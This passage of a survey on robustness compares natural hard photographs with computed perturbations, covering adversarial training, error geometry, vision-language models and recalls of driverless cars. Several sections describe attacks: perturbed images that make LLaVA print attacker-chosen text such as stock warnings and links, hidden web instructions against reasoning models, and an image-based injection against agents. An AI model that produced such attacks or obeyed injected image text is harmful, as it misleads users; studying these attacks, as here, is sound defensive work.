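Accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R rose in all seven cases, by about 5 to 10 points, while accuracy on ImageNet-A rose in two and fell in five. Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain the falls, because Discrete ViT and one version of ViT-Ti/16 improved on clean pictures but got worse on ImageNet-A. Some of the differences are small. For ViT-Ti/16 they amount to 30 to 50 photographs, and another training run might reverse them. But the contrast with ImageNet-R is too consistent to be an accident of training.

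The same contrast appears within one network. When Herrmann and colleagues disabled dropout for perturbed images, pyramid adversarial training raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R by 14.1 points but lowered its accuracy on the natural hard photographs in ImageNet-A by 3.4 points. A researcher who tested on only one of these datasets would have chosen or rejected this version depending on which one they used. Reports that adversarial training improves "robustness to distribution shift" are therefore of little use unless they specify the shift.

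Herrmann and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the poor results on photographs. They mapped which parts of a picture the transformer used and found that the pixel-trained version concentrated tightly on what it identified as the object. This should help when the background is misleading. But if the network has identified the wrong thing, or only part of the object, it ignores other parts of the picture that might have corrected the mistake. The pyramid-trained version spread its attention more evenly across the photographs in ImageNet-A. The maps suggest that attention caused the difference in accuracy, but they don't prove it.

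*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found smaller effects with RLAT, a method tuned to do well on corrupted images. On 100-category versions of the tests, RLAT changed accuracy by +0.4 points on ImageNet-A, −0.1 on ImageNet-R and +1.1 on Stylized ImageNet. The lack of improvement on the renditions in ImageNet-R is an exception to the pattern above. The paper concludes that no method was best on every shift and that improvements were small unless training included the shift being tested.

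### Scale

Large networks benefit more than small ones from training on perturbed images. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning from clean and perturbed images together. They tested this by running clean images through the auxiliary normalisation layers that AdvProp had fitted to perturbed ones. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for EfficientNet-B0 but only 1.9 for the larger EfficientNet-B7, so the larger network represented the two kinds of image more similarly.

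Scale also reduces the loss of clean accuracy from full adversarial training, in which the model sees only perturbed images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* used a method called AdvXL. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone had 73.0% clean accuracy, while a billion-parameter model also trained on more than a billion captioned web images had 83.9%. Adding the more varied images of ImageNet-21K raised a mid-sized model's clean accuracy from 74.8% to 75.8% with the same number of training steps.

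By the formula for relative robustness, adversarial training should more easily improve accuracy on natural photographs if it reduces clean accuracy less. But the AdvXL evaluation covers only clean and perturbed ImageNet pictures, so it doesn't show how the models would do on ImageNet-A. The largest model trained only against max-norm perturbations but also resisted ℓ2 perturbations on 70.4% of pictures, which shows that its resistance extends to other small perturbations.

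A high score on ImageNet-A would be hard to interpret, because a model can do well through extra data alone. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) tested networks trained on about a billion Instagram pictures without adversarial training. The largest scored 61.0% on ImageNet-A, while a smaller network of the same family trained only on ImageNet scored 10.2%. That gain is partly due to the network's size, but it is about seven times what AdvProp added to EfficientNet-B7. More data doesn't reliably improve robustness either. Taori and colleagues found that a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million extra pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2.

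Measuring what adversarial training contributes at this scale would require training two models of the same size on the same billion images, one with adversarial perturbations and one without, and comparing them on hard photographs and renditions.

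## Whether better performance on natural images protects against perturbations

A model could classify every real photograph correctly and still fail on perturbed ones, because computed perturbations almost never occur in real photographs. Better performance on natural images therefore does not guarantee protection against perturbations, but it might help in practice if the training that removes errors on hard photographs also moves the remaining errors further from ordinary images. For one kind of ordinary error, the expected increase in distance can be calculated with simple geometry.

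### Errors in random noise and the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) start from a picture that the model classifies correctly. They add Gaussian noise, which shifts each colour value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. They then relate the share μ of noisy versions that the model gets wrong to the ℓ2 distance between the clean picture and its nearest error.

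There is an exact answer if the decision boundary, the surface between right and wrong answers, is flat:

1. The shortest route from the picture to the boundary is a straight line perpendicular to it. Call its length d.
2. The noise has a component along this line. However many colour values the picture has, this component follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
3. Movement parallel to the boundary never crosses it, so the noisy picture is an error exactly when the component exceeds d.
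4. Therefore μ = 1 − Φ(d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Solving for the distance gives

d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

Noise with σ = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale is plainly visible, at about 25 steps out of 255. If the model gets 1% of the noisy versions wrong, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233 from the original image. On a typical ImageNet input with 150,528 colour values, the noise has a length of about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8, so the nearest error is 167 times closer than a typical noisy picture. Very little of the noise points towards the boundary, because of the same cancellation that made random perturbations so weak in the earlier linear example.

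| Error rate in noise, μ | Distance to the nearest error | The same change spread evenly, in steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 0.233 | 0.15 |
| 0.01% | 0.372 | 0.24 |
| 1 in a million | 0.475 | 0.31 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.561 | 0.37 |

Cutting the error rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, moves the nearest error only 60% further away. Doubling the original distance of 0.233 would require cutting the error rate about 6,000-fold.

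The last column applies when all the weights have the same size, which is the best case for a max-norm attacker. Even at an error rate of one in 100 million, this attacker can cause an error by moving each colour value less than half a step, while the usual ImageNet budget is 4 steps. The error rate in this noise would have to be below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ for the nearest error to lie outside that budget, and no test set could distinguish that rate from 10⁻⁸. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it moves the boundary directly and doesn't depend on eliminating ordinary errors first.

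### Proof and measurement

The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have. Part of the support for applying it to them comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a 1975 theorem that covers a set of errors of any shape. If a share μ of the noisy pictures are errors, with μ below one half, then the median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is at most σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ). The median distance equals this limit when the boundary is flat and is smaller for every other shape.

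The theorem doesn't limit how far the clean picture is from an error, and an attacker normally starts from the clean picture. For example, a model could go wrong only on pictures more than 38.96 away from the clean one. About 1% of noise samples with σ = 0.1 are that long, so the model's error rate in this noise is about 1%. A typical noisy picture is then about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean picture is 38.96 from one instead of 0.233.

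For clean images, the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error is an empirical fit. For each test image, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line expected for a flat decision boundary. The adversarially trained model deviated most from this line, with errors farther away than predicted.

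The formula fits single pictures only loosely. Noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet model label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a clearer exception, because it resists small perturbations much better than an ordinary network but does no better in noise.

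In the formula, μ is the error rate on noisy copies of one picture, whereas ImageNet-A measures errors on new scenes. By this argument, learning to recognise a dragonfly from an odd angle moves a model's nearest errors farther away only if the model also makes fewer mistakes in noise. Those mistakes are hard to reduce. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy pictures with σ = 0.15, it classified 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of the noisy test pictures.

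Measuring accuracy in noise is an easy way to check a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that only hid the gradient from the attacker, and none of them improved accuracy in noise.

### Two spheres

Nobody can write down the true boundary between classes of photographs. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) therefore introduces a task where the boundary is known. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the model has to tell which sphere the point is on.

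A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million new points without error, which suggests an error rate of at most about one in 10 million. The search for errors used a version of PGD that projects each step back onto the starting point's own sphere, so every point it visits is a legitimate input with a known class. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error found was 0.18, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

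Gilmer and colleagues proved that this is not a peculiarity of one network. For any model that gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 500, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in 10 million. The limit grows as slowly as the distance in the noise formula, because the same function of μ appears in both. Here, though, the theorem covers ordinary inputs, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary.

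Adversarial examples disappear only when the error rate is exactly zero. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that squares its internal signals, which suits a task about distances. Trained on 50 million points, it found a perfect solution and had no adversarial examples. Trained on one million, it made no errors on 20 million test points, and they estimated its error rate at 10⁻²⁰. But 325 of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were outside the correct range, so adversarial examples still existed. When they started the network from a perfect solution and kept training it, the average loss fell but errors reappeared within 1,000 steps. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which a few extremely rare errors hardly affect.

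A different method can solve the task with less data. The method in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) links any two points whose distance is below a threshold slightly above √2. Random points on the inner sphere are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart and those on the outer sphere about 1.84, so the inner points form one tightly linked group and the outer points stay isolated. Moving a point slightly doesn't change its links. Even with a modest training set, the resulting classifier makes almost no errors on original or perturbed points.

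A limit this strict probably doesn't apply to photographs. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, and Gilmer and colleagues found a counterexample in MNIST. They constructed an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. So the error rate alone doesn't force errors to be close to the digits, which leaves room to make a network more robust without first making it more accurate. This fits the success of adversarial training, which has increased robustness without reducing test error.

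The spheres example shows that very high accuracy does not guarantee robustness. It leaves open whether image models that have become much better at hard natural photographs have also become more robust to perturbations.

### More data and the same weakness

Most of the progress on ImageNet-A has come from larger networks and more data. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained on extra pictures reached only 11.4%. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and it classifies a photograph by finding the category name that matches it best. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest version of CLIP gets 77.5% of ImageNet-A right.

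The amount of data doesn't fully explain the scores. An open copy of CLIP, trained on a different collection of 400 million pictures, scored 46.5%, while OpenAI's model of the same size scored 70.8%. OpenAI has not released its collection, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

Wang and colleagues then attacked CLIP with full access to its weights and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They compared it with versions that other researchers had briefly fine-tuned on perturbed ImageNet pictures using TeCoA and FARE. They also compared it with their own ΔCLIP, which they trained on perturbed pictures from the start. They measured scores under attack on 1,000 random pictures per test.

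| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-A, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-A, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6% | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% | 17.4% | 1.2% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.1% | 32.5% | 35.7% | 2.1% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 35.4% | 2.6% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 42.5% | 3.0% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 46.1% | 60.0% | 21.6% |

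CLIP is by far the best of these models on hard natural photographs, but it has no measurable resistance to perturbations. Its accuracy under attack was 0% on all 15 classification tests that Wang and colleagues tried, so even a ResNet-50 that fails on nearly all of ImageNet-A could not score lower. One of those tests was CIFAR-10, where CLIP classifies 94.9% of clean images correctly.

The four fine-tuned versions rank in exactly the opposite order on clean and attacked ImageNet-A. This pattern doesn't hold for every model, since ΔCLIP beats all four on both. ΔCLIP is also a larger network trained on over a billion images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its training method. Still, the table shows that better performance on hard photographs does not by itself protect a model against perturbations.

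Accuracy on hard photographs does matter once a model has some protection against perturbations, because the model can only keep correct answers it gave before the attack. Under attack, ΔCLIP keeps 80% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet but less than half of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-A. This is probably because photographs the model barely recognises are closer to its decision boundary, so a smaller perturbation can change its answer.

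### Vision-language models under white-box attack

CLIP's weakness carries over to systems built on it. In LLaVA, an open vision-language model, CLIP processes the picture and a language model answers questions about it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared the ordinary LLaVA-v1.5 with two protected versions. One uses the FARE encoder. For the other, Delta2, Wang and colleagues used perturbed pictures both to train the encoder and to teach the whole system to follow instructions. The attack budget was 4/255 for all three models, though their training budgets differed.

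| Model | Training budget | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | VQAv2 questions | TextVQA questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 2/255 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 9.1 | 20.1 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 8/255 | 95.4 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 32.4 | 61.5 |

The average combines accuracy from the two question columns with CIDEr scores from the caption columns. CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles those that people wrote and can exceed 100, so the average is not a percentage. The VQAv2 column is easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that, without an attack, ordinary LLaVA gets 71.5% on these questions and Delta2 gets 69.5%, so the two are almost equally useful on clean pictures. Under attack, ordinary LLaVA's accuracy falls to zero, while Delta2's drops by 8.5 points.

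An attacker can also make the model output a chosen text. Wang and colleagues chose six target texts, including a warning to sell one's stocks and a link to a website, and perturbed ten photographs to elicit each one. With a budget of 4/255, ordinary LLaVA produced the exact target text every time, while the protected versions never did. At 16/255, Delta2 produced it in 3.3% of cases, and the version with the FARE encoder, here trained at 4/255, produced it in 65%.

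### Reasoning time on both kinds of picture

All these models answer immediately, whereas reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, and a user can have them write more steps without retraining. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) asked whether extra reasoning makes OpenAI's models harder to attack. It often did when the attacks used text. When they hid instructions in web pages that a model had to read, more reasoning reduced the attack's success to zero in most settings.

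Zaremba and colleagues also ran the experiment that bears most directly on the two threat models, because it tested one model, o1-v, on both natural adversarial examples and perturbed images. o1-v is a version of OpenAI's o1 that accepts images. The natural examples were those in ImageNet-A. The perturbed images came from Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had perturbed by up to 16/255, using several public models to compute perturbations meant to transfer to Google's chatbot Bard. Zaremba and colleagues also tested the 200 originals. They listed the possible categories in the prompt, counted any wrong category as a success for the attacker, and varied how long the model reasoned.

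Accuracy generally rose with reasoning time on all three image sets. The figures for ImageNet-A and the original images are approximate because they were read off the published curves. Those for the perturbed images were calculated from the attack success rates, 46% and 39%, that McDonald and colleagues report for the same experiment.

| Pictures | Low end of the curve | High end of the curve |
|---|---|---|
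| ImageNet-A | about 72% | about 80% |
| Attack-Bard, originals | about 88% | about 93% |
| Attack-Bard, perturbed | 54% | 61% |

Extra reasoning raised o1-v's accuracy by about as many percentage points on the perturbed pictures as on the unperturbed ones. But the perturbations still lowered accuracy by about 32 points with the most reasoning, compared with about 34 with the least. Extra reasoning made the model somewhat better at recognising pictures in general but did almost nothing to reduce the damage from the attack. It removed more than a quarter of the errors on ImageNet-A and about 15% of those on the perturbed pictures.

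The experiment used only 200 pictures, so the seven-point difference amounts to 14 pictures. It was also an easy test, because nobody had selected or perturbed any of the pictures specifically to fool o1-v. An attacker with access to the model's weights would presumably have done far better than 39%.

### Why more reasoning doesn't undo a perturbation

McDonald and colleagues think the vision encoder turns the perturbed picture into a misleading internal description, which the language model then reasons about. They illustrate this with a perturbed photograph of an American coot, a black water bird. Ordinary LLaVA described it as an abstract picture of a person swimming. Given only this description and asked to choose a category, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. Delta2's description mentioned a black bird, possibly a duck. From that, Claude chose "redshank",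 another bird, with little reasoning and "American coot" with more.

The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) proposes that extra computation at inference protects a model more when its training data resemble the components of the attacked images. Under this hypothesis, models that already have some resistance to perturbations should gain more from reasoning than models with none.

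In a test on Attack-Bard, five models classified each picture twice, once immediately and once after describing it in detail. The three LLaVA models chose from 30 categories and the two larger models from 1,000, so scores are comparable only within each group.

| Model | Originals, immediate | Originals, reasoned | Perturbed, immediate | Perturbed, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
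| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that only the two adversarially trained models, FARE and Delta2, gained significantly on the perturbed pictures. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because they required significance at the 1% level, and ordinary LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points would have passed at 5%. FARE gained 9.5 points, which amounts to six more pictures than LLaVA, and they didn't test whether the two gains differ significantly.

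The accuracy gap between original and perturbed images is better evidence. Reasoning widened it for all three models without adversarial training, for example from 31.5 to 37.5 points for ordinary LLaVA. The gap stayed at 5.5 points for FARE, and Delta2 had almost no gap to begin with. Size didn't help either, since the models with 72 and 90 billion parameters lost far more accuracy to the perturbations than the small adversarially trained ones.

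In another test, the model had to name the shape, colour or texture of an object while a white-box PGD attack pushed it towards a particular wrong answer. As a crude substitute for reasoning, McDonald and colleagues repeated a warning in the prompt up to five times and counted how many PGD steps the attack then needed. At the very large budget of 64/255, five warnings raised the average from 25 steps to 63 for Delta2, from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE and from 6.2 to 7.4 for ordinary LLaVA. At 16/255, FARE gained more than it had at 64/255, rising from 19 steps to 27, and no attack on Delta2 succeeded within 100 steps. FARE's larger gain fits the hypothesis, because the smaller budget keeps the attacked pictures closer to those FARE was trained on.

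Perturbations against ordinary LLaVA looked like noise and didn't change the object's shape. To make Delta2 answer "Cube", however, the attack had to make a round object look like a cube to a person too.

In the cleanest test, McDonald and colleagues compared InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, with a version of it in which they had briefly fine-tuned only the vision encoder on perturbed pictures. They forced both versions to reason for a set length, up to thousands of tokens. Longer reasoning clearly improved the fine-tuned version's accuracy on Attack-Bard but barely improved the original's. For one picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the fine-tuned version mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original mentioned it four times, wrote that it was absent, and got the answer wrong.

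In the same experiment, higher initial robustness did not always mean a larger gain from reasoning. With encoders fine-tuned on a small perturbation budget, such as 4/255, the model started with higher accuracy on perturbed pictures but gained little from further reasoning. These encoders had also lost accuracy on clean pictures. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already achieved most of the possible gain.

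### Models from 2026

The transfer attacks on commercial models described earlier support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are much more capable than CLIP or o1-v, but large perturbations computed on public models still fooled both models on most pictures.

High reasoning effort also did not make GPT-5.5 harder to attack in tests by Nie and colleagues. This would be expected if the attack corrupts the vision encoder's output before the model starts reasoning, although OpenAI has not published how GPT-5.5 processes images. McDonald and colleagues recommend combining adversarial training with extra reasoning, but mainly for models used in security, because adversarial training can make a model worse at everything else.

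## Which notion better anticipates failures in deployment

Resistance to one kind of example brings little protection against the other, so a developer has to decide which failures to prepare for. A set of examples can anticipate failures in four senses:

1. It shows the kinds of failure that will occur.
2. It predicts how often they will occur.
3. It ranks models in the order in which they will perform in use.
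4. It limits how bad the worst case can be.

Natural adversarial examples anticipate deployment failures better in the first sense, and norm-bounded perturbations do so better in the fourth. An ordinary random sample of inputs does better than both in the second sense, and usually in the third.

### The case for natural examples

The argument that natural examples show the right kinds of failure has two premises:

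1. Deployed systems mostly receive inputs that nobody has altered to fool them.
2. The failures on record resemble those that a search through unaltered inputs would find.
3. Natural adversarial examples therefore show the kinds of failure that occur better than perturbations do.

Cars are a good test because manufacturers file public reports on safety defects with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency later upgraded the investigation because, according to NHTSA, FSD either did not detect poor camera visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash in the cases it had reviewed. NHTSA (2026) reports that Tesla's answers revealed more crashes,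 and that in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Nobody tampered with these inputs. In a request to Tesla that covers nine crashes, NHTSA calls glare, fog and dust relatively common in driving. The first premise holds here, but the second holds only if a person could have made out the vehicle ahead in the camera's picture. If glare had washed the vehicle out, the picture would not be a natural adversarial example, and the reviewers of ImageNet-A would have discarded it. No classifier could recover the vehicle from such a picture, so the system would have to detect the poor visibility and slow down or alert the driver.

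### Perception errors and planning errors

Both notions of adversarial example concern classifiers, so at best they anticipate perception errors, in which a self-driving car misjudges what is in front of it. They don't anticipate planning errors, in which the car perceives the scene correctly but does the wrong thing.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, filed at least six recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. The causes given below come mostly from Waymo itself. Its cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, and does not separate the two.

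The school bus recall is a clearer example. Waymo's cars stopped for buses with flashing red lights and then drove on too early. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 software release changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was in the way and moved. Police issued 12 citations, but there were no collisions.

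In April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but drove in anyway, as Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

The same month, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs that closed freeway ramps and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed lanes. For those seven, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the cars did not recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

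Waymo issued two more recalls in November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

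| Failure | What the car got wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, poor visibility | Lost or never detected the vehicle ahead | Perception |
| Waymo, chains and gates | Detection of the barrier or response to it | Not separated |
| Waymo, school buses | Judged itself to be in the bus's way | Prediction and planning |
| Waymo, flooded road | Detected the water and drove on | Planning |
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps | Did not recognise closure signs | Perception |
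| Waymo, Bay Area freeway lanes | Missed the construction zone or ranked it too low | Not separated |
| Waymo, police directions | Lost sight of the officer | Perception, or failure to remember |

The failures in the table fit the first premise well, since every one has an ordinary cause, but they fit the second only in part. A closure sign that a person can read but the software does not recognise resembles the dragonfly that a classifier labels "skunk". But no collection of photographs would have revealed the errors with the school bus or the flood, because the software had recognised both. The hidden police officer is a borderline case, because a single frame without the officer is not misleading and the mistake appears only over several seconds.

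One could save the second premise by searching for bad behaviour instead of misclassified images. Waymo already does something like this. It found the first school bus event by monitoring its cars in the field, and its engineers identified the cause while analysing why such events had become more frequent. This is the same kind of search that produced ImageNet-A, except that it selects wrong actions from a pool of drives.

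Failures that a company finds this way are a good guide to its later ones, though a company may know which kind of failure to expect and still not remove it. Waymo updated its software for construction zones in June 2026, yet in November California barred its cars from the state's freeways because they had entered active construction zones again. Claims Journal also reports that NHTSA is examining whether the school bus update worked, since most of the violations happened after Waymo installed it.

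One of the later school bus violations had a human cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Both notions of adversarial example treat human judgement as the standard, but here a person made the perception error.

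Medical systems can also fail without giving a wrong label. In Thai clinics, Google tested a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that it rejected about a fifth of the photographs nurses had taken because their quality was too low to grade. The system was working as designed, but patients whose photographs it rejected needed another examination. A search for misclassified photographs would have missed this problem because the rejected photographs received no label, but a trial with photographs from the clinics would have revealed it.

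### Attacks tried on commercial products

If perturbations anticipated failures in deployment, attacks that work in the laboratory should also work on products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, using four car models from 2023 and 2024 from leading brands in the United States, though they do not say which car is which. Each car uses a camera to read traffic signs and displays them to the driver.

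The researchers printed stickers with computed patterns and put them on real signs to hide the signs from the cars' cameras. They rebuilt three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, and computed each on two public object detectors, which gave six stickers for each function they attacked. Two of the cars can read stop signs and three can read speed limit signs, with one car doing both, so there were five functions and 30 combinations. The researchers drove towards every sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as a success if the car never displayed the sign when the driver needed it.

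| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The ranking of attacks in the laboratory results was also wrong, since the attack with the highest published rate never worked.

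The low average understates the risk, because both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. An attacker can rent that car, try all six stickers and keep one that works. Such an attacker needs only one vulnerable function, and one of the five failed every time.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars remember signs. They showed a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Memory makes signs harder to hide and easier to fake. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability s, independently of the others. Hiding a real sign requires success every time, and faking one requires success only once:

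chance of hiding = sⁿ,  chance of faking = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If a detector has 20 independent chances to recognize a sign on each approach, an attack that works 90% of the time keeps the sign hidden throughout only 12% of approaches. An attack that fakes a sign just 10% of the time succeeds at least once in 88% of them. On a similar measure, the success rates of some published attacks fall from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker has full access to the model.

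The researchers suggest that memory of signs is a major reason the attacks failed on real cars, but their results fit this explanation poorly. The one car without such a memory resisted all six stickers, and the car whose stop sign function failed does remember signs. The commercial detectors probably differ from the public ones in other ways that matter more.

These stickers are perturbations only in a loose sense, because they change a small part of the sign drastically and would exceed any of the usual max-norm budgets. High robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore does not guarantee that a model will resist them. The study also measured what the car displayed, not whether it would have crashed.

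Face recognition has failed both with and without an attack. Gilmer and colleagues cite researchers who built glasses that fooled a recognition system, and hackers who said they had broken the iPhone X's face unlock. They also cite a news report that Apple gave a refund after a woman said the phone could not tell Chinese people apart. This last failure needs no attack, although a thief who happens to resemble the owner could exploit it. None of the three involves a small change to a digital file.

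As described earlier, public collections of incidents, including MITRE's ATLAS, offer little evidence that criminals use computed perturbations.

### Attacks that nobody records

An obvious objection is that a successful attack leaves no record. Regulators learn of a robotaxi in a closed lane because people can see it there, but when a forged product photograph misleads a shopping assistant, both the photograph and the resulting recommendation look ordinary.

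The force of this objection depends on how likely someone is to notice. If investigators recognise each successful attack with probability d, the chance that N attacks all stay off the record is

(1 − d)ᴺ.

The lack of recorded attacks is better evidence that attacks are rare for cars than for image moderation or AI assistants, because attacks on cars are more likely to be detected. A crash leads to an inquiry, often with camera footage, that would probably find a sticker on a sign. Detection is much less likely when the attacker only wants a file to pass a filter. If each attack has a 50% chance of being detected (d = 50%), five attacks would all go unnoticed only 3% of the time, whereas with d = 1%, even 300 attacks would all go unnoticed 5% of the time.

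AI agents are the strongest counterexample to the first premise. An attacker can reach every agent that opens a web page by putting one picture on it, whereas someone who wants to fool cars has to visit each sign and affects only the cars that pass it. The owner of the page also controls the exact pixel values. An agent that compares products may receive most of its pictures from people with a motive to influence it, and they could use perturbed product photographs like those of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier.

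McDonald and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles an attack on such an agent. They started with a photograph of baseball players and added text containing an insult to the user and a refusal to answer. The attacker perturbed the picture by up to 16/255 to make the model repeat this text. In some runs, they prompted the model to ignore any text in the picture and describe the rest. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps of PGD, averaged over two runs. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce the attacker's text.

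| Model | Adversarial training | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA | Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The warning protected only the model with extensive adversarial training. This result comes from only two runs, but searching ordinary photographs would not have revealed the difference, because none contains a pattern that makes a model repeat a stranger's text. For agents that read untrusted pictures, perturbations may therefore show the relevant kind of failure better than natural examples do, even though nobody has yet documented criminals using perturbations.

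Natural examples are also limited to the images in the search pool. City-street photographs include no closed freeway lanes, and pictures taken before a software change can't show what the change will break. Waymo's feature for not blocking buses, for example, was harmless until the August 2025 release. By contrast, a perturbation attack adapts to a new model because the attacker recomputes the perturbation for it.

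### How often failures will occur

Neither notion predicts a failure rate without a further number. DeiT-base gets 71.8% of ImageNet-A wrong. Suppose that it gets 5% of ordinary pictures wrong and that a share h of the pictures in use is as hard as ImageNet-A. Its overall error rate is then

h × 71.8% + (1 − h) × 5%.

The overall error rate is 5.7% if h, the share of naturally hard inputs in deployment, is 1%, and 11.7% if h is 10%. Testers can't estimate h from ImageNet-A because it contains only filtered pictures. Robust accuracy has a similar limitation. It measures performance when every input is attacked, so testers still have to guess how many inputs attackers will supply.

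People searching for natural adversarial examples could estimate the failure rate from the unfiltered pool if the pool resembles deployment inputs and they count the examples they discard. The recall reports omit the equivalent count. Waymo lists 16 collisions with chains and gates, but not how many chains and gates its cars passed safely.

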